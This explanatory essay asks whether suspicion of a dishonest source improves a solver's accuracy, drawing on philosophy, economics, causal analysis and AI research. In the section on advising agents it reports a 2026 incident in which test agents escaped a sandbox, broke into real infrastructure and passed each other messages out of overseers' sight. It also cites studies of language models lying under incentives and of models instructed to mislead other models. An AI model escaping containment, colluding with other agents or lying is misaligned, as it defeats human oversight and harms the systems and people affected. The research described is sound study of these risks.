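# When suspicion of a dishonest source makes a solver more accurate

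## Sources, solvers and vigilance

Advice is sometimes meant to mislead the person receiving it, and it often does. But a receiver who suspects this may ignore the advice, check it, or draw conclusions from the fact that it was given, and can then answer more accurately than a receiver who trusted it. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have each studied parts of this situation, often under different names.

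A lie can leave a solver better off than an honest mistake would, if suspicion leads the solver to check the answer. Imagine a quiz that asks whether two, three, four or five prime numbers lie between 80 and 100. The right answer is three (83, 89 and 97). Another player, who knows this and wins if the first player loses, sends the message "It's four." The first player remembers that rule, grows suspicious, goes through the odd numbers one by one, finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and answers three. If the same message had come from a friend who wanted to help but had counted 91 as a prime, the player would have trusted the friend and answered four without checking.

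The source gives the advice, the solver receives it and must answer, and the advice itself is the hint. Some studies call the source an advisor, sender or speaker, and the solver a player, receiver or listener. Either can be a person or an AI agent, which is a language model (a program that produces text) set up to take actions as well as write. One quiz question is weak evidence. If the friend had counted correctly, the trusting solver would have been right without any work, so whether suspicion "helped" depends on what one compares it with.

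### Honesty and accuracy

A hint is honest if the source believes it and gives it to help, and dishonest if the source gives it to mislead. Either kind can be right or wrong, as the prime-number question shows. A helpful source who counts correctly says "three", which is honest and right. The friend who miscounts and says "four" is honest and wrong. The rival who knows the answer is three and says "four" is dishonest and wrong. A rival who miscounts, believes the answer is four, and says "three" to mislead the solver is dishonest but right.

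Philosophers have long used a case like that last one, though it looks contrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes it from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner in the Spanish Civil War tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find the man in the cemetery and arrest him. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, because to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false, to another person, with the intention that this person believe it.

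A hint can be dishonest without being a lie. A rival could say of 91, "It isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5," which is true but invites the solver to conclude wrongly that 91 is prime. Philosophers call this paltering. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In a double bluff, the source tells the plain truth and expects the solver to disbelieve it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an old joke about a traveller who truthfully says he is going to Pinsk so that his distrustful companion will think he is going to Minsk. A double bluff works only on a solver who is already suspicious, so a clever source can exploit suspicion too.

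When the source is a language model, it is less obvious what "believes" means. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws the same line as above: a system is dishonest if it states something it "believes" to be false, and incompetent if it states a falsehood that it assesses to be true. It adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot find out what a model assesses to be true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) work around this by asking a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treating a consistent answer as its belief, B. They then put the model in a situation that rewards saying something else, and record its statement, S. If S differs from B, the model has lied; if B differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate; if the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model has no consistent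 belief to lie about. The test covers only explicit falsehoods, so a model that misleads with true statements would pass it. Experimenters who study solvers can often avoid the problem by telling the source to mislead, which makes the dishonest purpose part of the set-up.

### Attempted and successful deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but deception has to succeed. Traditionally, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. By this definition, the rival in the quiz lied to the solver but did not deceive the solver, who never came to believe that the answer was four.

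If "deceived" strictly meant believing the false answer that the source wanted to plant, there would be almost nothing to study, because a deceived solver that answers as it believes gets the question wrong. So when researchers ask whether deception can make a solver more accurate, "deceived" has to refer to the attempt: a deceived solver is one that has received a dishonest hint, whatever it then made of the hint. An average over deceived solvers therefore mixes some that believed the lie with others that recognized it and perhaps a few that never read it. Even a solver that recognizes the lie can be wrong, since after ruling out "four" it still has to choose among two, three and five.

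### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), the usual starting point for work on how people handle unreliable informants, claims that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. It explains the need for these mechanisms by the differing interests of speakers and listeners. Other people are wrong about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so we should benefit from relying on their competence, even blindly. But a listener benefits when a message is true and relevant, while a speaker benefits when it has the intended effect, which a false message sometimes achieves better. Without some defence, listening could therefore do people more harm than good.

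The defence has two parts. One is vigilance towards the source, which means judging whether the speaker is competent and benevolent. The answers vary with topic, audience and circumstance. In the paper's example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but she is less trustworthy about a print of her own that she wants to sell. Tracking these differences precisely takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness instead.

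The other part is vigilance towards the content. A logical proof is believable and a flat contradiction unbelievable whoever presents it, but a listener has to compare most statements with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues argue that this takes less effort than it sounds, because understanding a statement already brings some related beliefs to mind and exposes any clash with them. The listener's response then depends on how firmly they hold each side. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, you dismiss the report. If a man you had taken for twenty-two tells you he is twenty-nine, you correct your guess. When you are confident of both the speaker and your own belief, you have to revise one or the other, and choosing usually takes thought. The quiz player was first vigilant towards the source, who would win if the player lost, and then towards the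 content, finding that 91 has factors.

Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. *Epistemic Vigilance* illustrates the difference with a crowded street, where we walk among strangers without fear of collision but still watch where others are going, mostly without noticing that we do, and pay more attention when somebody lurches. On an older view, held by the philosopher Thomas Reid and revived by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, people believe what they hear by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it. The paper gives the good reply that a person who was not already keeping watch could not recognise those circumstances.

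The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the basic tenets of their account. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that hearers' vigilance largely explains speakers' honesty. If so, vigilance helps listeners both by catching lies and by deterring speakers from trying others. An experiment that fixes in advance which hints are dishonest cannot measure this deterrence.

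What should make a solver doubt a source's motives in the first place? *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) gives a formal answer. The model supposes that a speaker recommends whatever is likely to steer a naive listener towards actions with a high joint reward, where

joint reward = λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward).

The number λ runs from 0, for a purely selfish speaker, to 1, for a purely altruistic one. The vigilant listener infers how good the recommended thing is likely to be by considering what the speaker stands to gain and how much the speaker cares about the listener. Suppose someone urges you to sign up for a credit card and will collect a $1,000 referral bonus if you do. The bonus is enough to explain the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence about the card. It is weaker still if it comes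 from a stranger rather than your partner. But when speaker and listener share the pay-off, the model predicts that a larger incentive should increase trust.

A selfish source in this model is indifferent to the solver rather than hostile. It becomes the rival in the quiz only when the rules reward it for the solver's mistakes.

### Suspicion, vigilance and discernment

Suspicion is the solver's belief that the source may be trying to mislead it. The quiz player who has just remembered the prize rule is already suspicious, even before doing anything about it. Suspicion can come and go with the situation, which is presumably why Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield model it as a state in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*.

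A solver is vigilant when it evaluates the source and the message so as to use good advice and reject bad. A collector who accepts Joan's opinion of a print in a museum, but gets a second opinion on one that Joan is selling, is being vigilant. Someone can be vigilant without any suspicion, as when rechecking the sums of a well-meaning friend who is bad at arithmetic. A solver so suspicious that it throws away every hint unread is not vigilant. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal serves a learner well in a world that mixes reliable and deceptive sources.

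Discernment is the ability to tell good hints from bad ones, and it shows only over many hints. Rejecting more bad hints doesn't prove discernment, because a solver who has become harder to persuade will also do that. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, separates the two using terms from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well an evaluation separates sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how convincing a claim must be to be accepted. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, draw a similar distinction between "truth sensitivity" and an overall threshold for judging things true.

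An invented example shows how a higher threshold for accepting hints can look like better discernment. Suppose a solver rates the plausibility of 100 good hints and 100 bad ones. Its ratings of each kind follow a bell curve, the two curves are equally wide, and the good hints score one standard deviation higher on average. The solver accepts every hint above some threshold. With a low threshold, it accepts 93 good hints and 69 bad ones. Then somebody warns it about liars, and it raises the threshold by one standard deviation. Now it accepts 69 good hints and 31 bad ones. The gap has grown from 24 to 38, but the solver is no better at telling good hints from bad. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* warns of this sort of error in research on misinformation and recommends measures such as the area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that the solver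 rates a randomly chosen good hint as more plausible than a randomly chosen bad one. Here it is about 0.76 both before and after the warning.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, apply the same distinction to language models, contrasting "selective discernment" with "blanket skepticism". Blanket skepticism is worse for a solver that needs advice. But a solver that distrusts every hint equally and works out every answer itself may still score very well without using any discernment. A rise in accuracy under suspicion is therefore not by itself evidence that the solver has learned to spot lies.

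### Agents that advise one another

Agents that act for users read a lot of text by writers who want something, such as sales pitches, sponsored reviews and suggestions from other agents. Language models often follow bad advice, and the consequences can be serious. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which several internal OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had discovered that they could leave one another messages by writing files to a package manager, a tool for installing software. One agent had noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline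 it had made up, and the first agent took the post as authorization and ran the code.

Whatever the posting agent intended, the receiving agent failed at the most basic part of vigilance towards the source. It did not ask who had written the message or whether the writer had authority to give permission.

Robinson and colleagues study this kind of influence using one language model as the solver and another as its advisor. The solver has to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best deal among online listings that include a scam, or choose which of several proposed changes to merge into a piece of software. The advisor sees what the solver sees and also knows the correct choice. Its instructions, which the solver cannot read, are either to give helpful and accurate advice or to steer the solver away from the best choice. This design clearly separates good advice from bad,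 but a benevolent advisor has no reason to be wrong, so the study does not test honest mistakes like those of the friend who miscounts the primes.

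## Helped compared with what?

Whether a lie helped a solver depends on what the solver's performance is compared with. It could otherwise have believed the same lie, had no hint, or had an honest hint. Attempts to define harm run into the same problem. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a specified default action and notes that everyday statements about harm often leave the alternative unstated. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default utility, a fixed point on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best.

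### Four comparisons

Take an invented solver that answers multiple-choice questions with four options each. With no hint it gets 82% right. Its accuracy with hints depends on whether the source is honest and whether the solver trusts it:

| | Trusting solver | Suspicious solver |
|---|---|---|
| Honest hints | 80% | 90% |
| Dishonest hints | 10% | 85% |

A trusting solver in this example repeats the hint, so the column for trusting solvers also gives the hint reliability, r, the probability that the hint names the correct answer. The honest source makes mistakes, and the dishonest source sometimes names the right answer by accident because it has misjudged which answer is correct.

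Now take the suspicious solver that receives dishonest hints and gets 85% right. Did deception help it?

| Comparison | What to subtract from the 85% | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over trusting the liar | accuracy of a trusting solver with dishonest hints | 85 − 10 = +75 |
| Gain over no hint | accuracy with no hint | 85 − 82 = +3 |
| Gain over trusted honest hints | accuracy of a trusting solver with honest hints | 85 − 80 = +5 |
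| Effect of dishonesty at equal suspicion | accuracy of an equally suspicious solver with honest hints | 85 − 90 = −5 |

Depending on the comparison, someone could report the same 85% as a very large benefit of deception, a small benefit or a small harm, with correct arithmetic in each case.

Economists who study communication face the same choice of baseline. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message damaging if the sender could have sent another that would have left the receiver better off, given how the receiver responds to messages. This is close to the comparison at equal suspicion. Sobel rejects the receiver's position before any message as a baseline, partly because a message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver's beliefs did not depend on it. The two baselines give different results for a source that reveals part of the truth when it could have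 revealed all of it. The receiver is better off than with silence but worse off than with full disclosure, just as the invented solver is 3 points above its unaided accuracy but 5 points below what it would have reached with honest hints.

### What each comparison can establish

The gain over trusting the liar is nearly always positive, because a source that knows the answer and wants to mislead will usually name a wrong option. A solver that trusts the source will repeat that option and do worse than blind guessing, so almost any other strategy would be an improvement. Ignoring the hint and picking one of the four options at random would get 25% right, 15 points more than trusting the source, without any knowledge of the question. The gain can fail to appear if the source is bad at misleading people or uses a double bluff. Otherwise, a positive result shows little more than that the lies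 were bad advice.

The size of the gain can still matter a great deal in practice. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of how web-browsing agents cope with online fraud, added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying. The warning reduced deception by 24 percentage points, whereas telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible reduced it by only 1. The unwarned agents were already somewhat suspicious (one detected 81% of the scams), so the 24-point reduction is the effect of making them more so. The warning also lowered task completion on legitimate websites by 3 points. Suspicion improves the use of honest hints in the invented table, but it may make real solvers do worse with honest sources.

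A gain over no hint is harder to get. A solver that ignored the hint and otherwise worked as usual would score 82%, the same as with no hint. If it scores 85%, either it learned something from the lie or suspicion made it work harder than it does alone, and this comparison doesn't show which. Suppose the solver would have scored 88% with no hint if it had been told to be careful. Then it did 3 points worse with the lies than it would have by being careful without them.

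The surprising claim is that a suspicious solver given lies can beat a trusting solver given honest hints. An honest source tries to help and usually knows something, so a solver that trusts it benefits from its knowledge. A liar withholds that knowledge and also tries to mislead, so one would expect the solver given lies to do worse. For it to do better, suspicion has to make up for both the lost help and the attempt to mislead.

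In the example, suspicion helps only because trusting the honest source is a mistake. The solver gets 82% right alone, but it gives up its own judgement to follow hints that are right 80% of the time. If the honest hints were right 95% of the time, the gain of 5 points from suspicion would become a loss of 10. The language models that Robinson and colleagues tested solved 71% of their tasks alone and 91% with honest advice, which leaves much less room for suspicion to do better than trust.

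Even when the surprise is real, it does not by itself show that dishonesty affected accuracy. Showing that requires two situations in which the source's honesty differs but the solver's suspicion is the same. The gain over trusting the liar is not enough, because the source is dishonest in both situations. Nor is the gain over no hint, where one situation has no source, or the gain over trusted honest hints, where both the source's honesty and the solver's suspicion differ. Only in the comparison at equal suspicion does the source's honesty alone differ, and in the example that comparison gives a negative result.

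In the prime-number quiz, the rival and the well-meaning friend sent the same wrong message, and a player equally suspicious of the friend would have checked that message too. At equal suspicion, then, dishonesty had no effect on that question, and the player's whole advantage came from suspicion. A source's purpose can change the solver's answer only through what the source says or through some clue that makes the solver suspicious.

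### Splitting the five points

The gain of 5 points over trusted honest hints splits into a part for suspicion and a part for dishonesty. First make the solver suspicious while the source stays honest. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Then make the source dishonest while the solver stays suspicious, and accuracy falls from 90% to 85%:

85 − 80 = (90 − 80) + (85 − 90) = 10 − 5 = 5.

The entire improvement came from suspicion. Making the solver suspicious without lying to it would have kept the 10-point gain and avoided the 5-point loss.

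The two changes can also happen in the opposite order, which makes their separate effects very different. If the source turns dishonest while the solver still trusts it, accuracy drops from 80% to 10%, a loss of 70 points. If the solver then becomes suspicious, accuracy rises to 85%, a gain of 75 points. The total effect is still a gain of 5 points.

The order matters because suspicion adds 10 points with an honest source and 75 with a dishonest one. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and here it is 65 points. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out a formula by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele that has a separate term for the interaction. With trust as the reference level, the formula gives −70 for dishonesty alone, +10 for suspicion alone and +65 for the two together in the invented example. Its one remaining term is zero here because the solver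 trusts the honest source. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that researchers often treat the joint term as a nuisance, and argue that it can be informative. In this case it measures how much of the lie's damage suspicion prevents, since dishonesty lowers a trusting solver's accuracy by 70 points and a suspicious solver's by only 5.

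Both orders are valid, and which is more useful depends on the question. The split into +10 and −5 shows whether a solver already on guard is better off with a liar. The split into −70 and +75 shows how bad an unnoticed lie is and how much noticing it recovers.

### When the lie itself arouses the suspicion

One might object that this accounting gives the lie too little credit, since it awards suspicion 10 points and penalizes the lie 5 even if the lie caused the suspicion. In the quiz, the player remembered the prize rule and would have distrusted any message from the rival. But suppose the player has forgotten the rule, and the rival says, "It's five: 83, 87, 89, 91 and 97." The player notices that 87 is 3 times 29, becomes suspicious of the rival, and checks every number. Without the lie, the player would not have become suspicious and so would not have checked.

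The objection is right about one question and wrong about another. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates the total effect of a cause, which includes everything the cause sets off along the way, from its effect when an intermediate variable stays at a fixed level. Pearl calls the second quantity the controlled direct effect and defines it as

CDE_z = E(Y_xz − Y_x\*z).

For a lie, Y is 1 if the solver answers correctly and 0 if it does not, x is a dishonest source, x\* is an honest source, z is the level of suspicion, and E is the average. If lies always arouse suspicion and honest hints never do, the total effect of dishonesty on accuracy is 85 − 80 = +5. With suspicion fixed, the effect is −5 for a suspicious solver and −70 for a trusting one, so a report of this effect has to state the level of suspicion.

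Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain treatment, and the treatment works for this patient only with aspirin. The treatment's total effect is good because the patient recovers, but it would do nothing if the patient still took no aspirin. A solver that becomes suspicious only when somebody lies to it is in a similar position, except that the lie would do harm without the suspicion.

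The total effect measures how the solver's accuracy would change if an honest source turned dishonest and the solver reacted as it normally does. Someone who can change only the source needs this number to decide whether to replace a dishonest source with an honest one. The effect at fixed suspicion compares the solver's accuracy with each source when it is already on guard. This comparison is useful to someone who can warn the solver or require it to check its answers whichever source it has.

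The same cause can do harm along one path and good along another. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* discusses the birth-control pill, which raises the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood and lowers it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. The net effect could be zero or even good, but a woman who would not become pregnant even without the pill gets only the harm. Likewise, a solver that would be suspicious even without the lie gets only the harm of the lie.

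The favourable total effect in the example also depends on suspecting almost every lie. Suppose the solver suspects a fraction q of the lies, trusts the rest, and always trusts honest hints. If the lies it suspects are otherwise like the ones it misses, its accuracy with a dishonest source is 10 + 75q, and the total effect of dishonesty is

(10 + 75q) − 80 = 75q − 70.

This is positive only if q is above 14/15, or about 93%. A solver that suspected nine lies in ten would still lose 2.5 points by having a dishonest source. If the source learned to avoid suspicion entirely, the loss would be 70 points.

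*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) measured a total effect of this kind in groups of language models piecing together a fact. One key agent was honest in some runs and deceptive in others, while a second key agent gave the same truthful testimony throughout. Deception lowered individual votes for the truth by about 51 percentage points. The votes fell this far even though the other agents were free to become suspicious and, for whatever reason, discussed the deceptive agent's evidence 17% more than the honest one's. When both key agents were honest, the others discussed their evidence equally.

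A lie can cause a particular right answer even if lies generally make players less accurate. Weinberger recalls a philosopher's example in which a squirrel kicks a rolling golf ball, making it less likely to reach the hole, but the ball goes in anyway. The kick caused the ball to go in, even though such kicks generally spoil the shot. In the same way, the rival who included 87 may have caused the player's right answer.

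### Hard cases

If a solver is suspicious of everyone, only the invented table's column for suspicious solvers applies: 90% with honest hints and 85% with dishonest ones. The total effect of dishonesty is then −5, the same as the effect at equal suspicion, because dishonesty can't make this solver more suspicious. The 80% in the table is for a different, more trusting solver, so 85% being higher doesn't show that dishonesty helped this one. If the solver is so suspicious that it never reads the hints, dishonesty has no effect on it. Sobel reaches the same conclusion about a receiver who acts the same way whatever the message.

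A lie that happens to be true, like the one that led the guards to the cemetery in Sartre's story, still counts as a dishonest hint, even though a solver who trusted it would have answered correctly. Of the 100 honest and 100 dishonest hints in the example, 90 name the right answer, and 10 of those come from the liar. Of the 110 wrong hints, 20 are honest mistakes. Sorting the hints by truth would not measure the effect of honesty, because a solver that repeats every hint would score 100% on the right hints and 0% on the wrong ones, whether or not the source was honest.

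A source can also give an accurate hint while being dishonest about its motive. For example, an adviser might secretly earn a commission on a product and correctly recommend it as the best one. The deception is about the adviser, not the product the solver is asking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly believes to be an informant, that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but wants him to think that the boss does.

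When measuring accuracy, we should classify a hint by whether its source wants the solver to get the question wrong. The adviser doesn't, so the recommendation counts as an honest hint, and hiding the commission matters because it keeps the solver trusting. With the invented numbers, hiding it lowers the solver's accuracy by 10 points, the difference between trusting and suspecting an honest hint. Where suspicion makes solvers reject good advice, as it sometimes did in *ScamWorld*, hiding the motive could even leave the solver better off.

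In *On Lying*, Augustine describes a hearer who believes the opposite of whatever a certain speaker tells him. The speaker knows robbers are waiting on a road and wants to save the hearer, so he says there are none, and the hearer stays away. The speaker doesn't believe this hint, so it isn't honest, but he means it to help, so it isn't dishonest in the sense used here either. A second distrusted speaker wants the hearer to be harmed, so he truthfully warns him about the robbers, and the hearer takes the road.

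Two ordinary sources might advise this hearer without knowing that he reverses everything. If the honest one warns him about the robbers, he takes that road and is robbed. If the dishonest one tells him the road is safe, he avoids it. He is equally suspicious of both, but dishonesty helps him. The definition therefore allows dishonesty to have a positive effect at equal suspicion. Whether the effect is positive or negative depends on what the solver does with its suspicion and how much the lie reveals.

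## What a lie can tell a solver who expects it

A solver can learn something from a false hint if it has some idea of how the source picks its lies. In the prime-number quiz, suppose the player is sure that the rival has counted correctly and will name a wrong number. If the rival says "It's four", the player can cross out four without checking any numbers for factors. How much this helps depends on the number of options and how the source chooses among the wrong ones.

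### From a hint to the odds

Suppose a question has K options, one of them right, and the source names option X. With probability r the source names the right answer. Otherwise it picks one of the K − 1 wrong options at random. The solver should compare how likely this hint was if X is right with how likely it was if X is wrong. If X is right, the probability of hearing "X" is r. If some other option is right, the source had to miss the right answer and then pick X from the K − 1 wrong ones, which has probability (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing the first by the second gives

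r(K − 1) / (1 − r).

By Bayes' rule, the solver multiplies the odds of X by this number, where the odds are the probability that X is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The other options keep their proportions to one another. With logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition:

new log-odds of X = old log-odds of X + log[r(K − 1) / (1 − r)].

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measures language models' responses to hints against the four-option version, log[3r/(1 − r)].

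The added term is zero when r = 1/K, because a source that is right exactly as often as chance, and wrong at random, gives the solver no information. The hint raises the odds of the named option when r is above 1/K and lowers them when r is below it. With four options, a hint from a source that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of the named option by 57, and a hint from one that is right 5% of the time divides them by a little over 6. If the source is never right, the solver can rule out the named option.

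On a yes-or-no question, a constant liar is as useful as a truth-teller, since crossing out one answer leaves the other. A source that is right 10% of the time is also as useful there as one that is right 90% of the time. With more options, the liar becomes much less useful. Crossing out one wrong option raises the accuracy of a solver with no idea of the answer from 25% to 33% when there are four options, and from 10% to 11% when there are ten. A truth-teller would raise it to 100% in both cases. If the solver has to name the year something happened, a false answer is almost useless.

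The solver also has to be fairly sure that the source is a liar before it counts a hint against the named option. Milder suspicion is only a reason to give the hint less weight. Suppose the source is either an expert who is right 90% of the time or a liar who is never right, and both pick their wrong answers at random. If the solver puts the probability of a liar at w, the hint is right with probability r = 0.9(1 − w). With four options, the hint counts against the named option only if w is above 72%. At w = 50%, r is 45%, and the hint should still more than double the odds of the named option. On a yes-or-no question, the threshold for w is lower, at 44%.

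### Liars who choose their lies

Real liars rarely pick their lies at random. Suppose a solver faces a question with four options and gives A a 45% chance of being right, B 35%, and C and D 10% each. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate. Without a hint, the solver answers A and is right on 45% of such questions.

Now add a source that knows the answer and always names a wrong option, picked at random. The solver crosses out the named option and takes the likeliest of the rest, which is B if the source named A, and A otherwise. Whenever A is right, the source names something else and the solver correctly answers A. When B is right, the solver gets it only if the source happens to name A, which it does a third of the time. The accuracy is

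45% + 35%/3 = 56.7%.

A cleverer liar knows what the solver believes and always names the wrong option that the solver finds most tempting. If A is right, that option is B. If anything else is right, it is A. The solver follows the same rule as before. When it hears "B" it answers A and is always right. When it hears "A" it answers B, which is right in 35 of the 55 cases in every hundred. So its accuracy is

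45% + 35% = 80%.

The solver does not need to know which of these two liars it faces to choose an answer, because with either one it should cross out the hinted option and take the best remaining one. But its confidence should depend on the liar. If it hears "B", it should be 69% sure of A if the liar picks at random, and certain of A if the liar picks the most tempting option.

The cleverer liar is also more dangerous to a solver that trusts it. A solver that repeats every hint is always wrong with either liar, but the results differ for one that assumes the source is right half the time. That solver triples the odds of whichever option the source names. If it hears "C", the weight on C rises from 10 to 30, still below the 45 on A, so it stays with A. If it hears "B", the weight on B rises from 35 to 105, so it switches to B. This solver is never right with the cleverer liar. With the random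 liar, it is right only when A is correct and the source names C or D, which happens 30% of the time.

A third liar might name only options that the solver finds unlikely. When A or B is right, it names C or D with equal probability. When C or D is right, it names the other of those two. Both solvers still answer A, so they score the same as they would with no hint.

| What the source does | Half-trusting solver | Solver that knows the source always lies |
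|---|---|---|
| Gives no hint | 45% | 45% |
| Names an unlikely wrong option | 45% | 45% |
| Names a wrong option at random | 30% | 56.7% |
| Names the most tempting wrong option | 0% | 80% |

Among these liars, the more a lie harms the half-trusting solver, the more it helps the solver that expects lies. To do the most harm, the source has to name A whenever A is wrong, so when it names B instead, the solver can infer that A is right. The random liar names A on only 18% of questions, so the solver learns much less when it names another option. The third liar never names A, so the solver learns nothing about A, the option it was going to choose.

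A liar that follows a fixed rule can reveal even more. Suppose a source always names the option after the correct one, so it says B when the answer is A, C when it is B, D when it is C, and A when it is D. The source never tells the truth, but a solver that knows the rule gets every question right. Sobel proves a general version of this for games in which sending a message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. If the sender permutes its messages and the receiver changes its reading of them to match, the outcome stays the same, even if the messages are now false in their ordinary sense. Sobel's everyday examples are sellers who overstate the quality of their goods and referees who overstate the ability of job candidates. Readers who fully expect the exaggeration and correct for it end up with accurate beliefs.

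### Full honesty as an upper limit

A lie that raises a solver's accuracy from 45% to 80% still helps less than the truth, which would have raised it to 100%. This is obvious when the source knows the answer, and a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell covers the less obvious case where the source has only partial evidence.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defines an experiment as a set of probability distributions over what an observer will see, one for each possible state of the world. A source's way of giving hints fits this definition. One experiment is more informative than another if, whatever decision the observer faces, any expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever the first experiment is "sufficient" for the second, meaning that one can generate the second signal from the first "by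 an additional randomization" (QuantEcon, *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*). In the 1951 paper he proved the converse only for two states. Kosenko (2021) credits Blackwell's papers of 1951 and 1953 with the full equivalence, but the limit on lies requires only that sufficiency implies greater informativeness.

When the source gives hints, full honesty cannot leave the solver worse off than any policy of lying. If the source reports everything it knows, the solver can apply the liar's rule, including any coin tosses, to the true report and respond to the resulting lie as it would have responded to the liar. It would then do exactly as well as with the real liar, and it may have a better use for the true report.

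This applies to an ideal solver, which knows how the source behaves and draws every correct conclusion without effort. A real solver may think less after a hint it trusts than after one it doubts, so it could do better with the lie without contradicting Blackwell's theorem.

The honest source also has to be able to say everything it knows, or a lie can be more useful. Suppose a source knows only that one particular option, picked at random from the three wrong ones, is wrong. Asked to name an answer, an honest source can only guess among the remaining three, so it is right a third of the time. The solver with beliefs of 45%, 35%, 10% and 10% can use these guesses to reach 46.7% accuracy. A dishonest source with the same knowledge names the option it knows to be wrong, and a solver that knows this reaches 56.7%. The lie is more useful here, even to an ideal solver, only because the rules of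 the quiz make the honest source say less than it knows. If the honest source could say "It isn't C", for example, that would be just as useful as the lie.

If a suspicious solver given lies outscores a trusting solver given honest hints, the honest source may have known less than the liar or said less than it knew. If neither is true, the trusting solver made poor use of the hints.

### Sources that adapt

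Crossing out the hint works only while the source keeps lying. If the source notices what the solver is doing, it can tell the truth. The solver will then cross out the right answer every time and score 0%, like Augustine's hearer who takes the road with the robbers on it.

A more cautious source might make its hints uninformative by naming the right answer a quarter of the time (r = 1/4) and a random wrong option otherwise. Each option is then equally likely to be named whatever the answer is, so no solver can learn anything from the hint. But the source also misleads trusting solvers less, since a solver that repeats every hint now gets 25% right instead of 0%.

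The source in the example doesn't have to go that far. When it tells the truth 10% of the time, the solver's accuracy falls from 56.7% to 51%, and the gain disappears at about 21%. Below that point, hearing "A" makes the solver switch to B. Above it, the hint still shifts the solver's beliefs slightly, but A remains the more likely answer, so the solver keeps it.

Mixing in truth works this well only if the lies are random. Suppose the cleverer liar tells the truth a quarter of the time and otherwise names the most tempting wrong option. Its hints are right exactly as often as chance, but the solver reaches 65%. A hint of "B" still usually means the answer is A, and a hint of "C" can only be true, because this source never uses C as a lie. How much a solver can learn therefore depends on the pattern of the source's errors as well as how often it is right.

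*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) models a source that has to guess how its audience will react. The setting is the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies pretended to aim at Calais and landed in Normandy. The sender announces where it will attack, and the two sides' interests are directly opposed. If both sides are fully rational and know it, the announcement is uninformative and the defender ignores it. Crawford therefore adds players who follow simple rules. Some senders always lie and others always tell the truth, while some receivers always believe the message and others always believe the opposite. To fool the more common kind of simple receiver, a sophisticated sender lies if most of them believe the message and tells the truth if most believe the opposite.

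A sophisticated receiver in this model does not gain by inverting the message. In the version that resembles the actual invasion, it defends Calais whatever the message. It knows that the attack may come in Normandy, but it would lose more by leaving Calais undefended. A receiver that always inverts is not fooled by habitual liars, but it is wrong whenever the sender is a habitual truth-teller.

### Cheap talk and noise

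Economists call costless messages that anyone can send, true or false, cheap talk. In an equilibrium of the standard model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), the sender chooses the best messages given how the receiver reacts, and the receiver reads them correctly given how the sender chooses them. There is always an equilibrium, called babbling, in which the messages carry no information (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives both sides the same pay-offs as babbling.

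In the example, the solver can guarantee at least 45% by ignoring the source, and the source can keep the solver from getting more than 45% by naming options at random. So the solver gets 45% if both sides play as well as possible. The solver reached 80% because the cleverer liar had worked out what the solver believed but not how it would respond.

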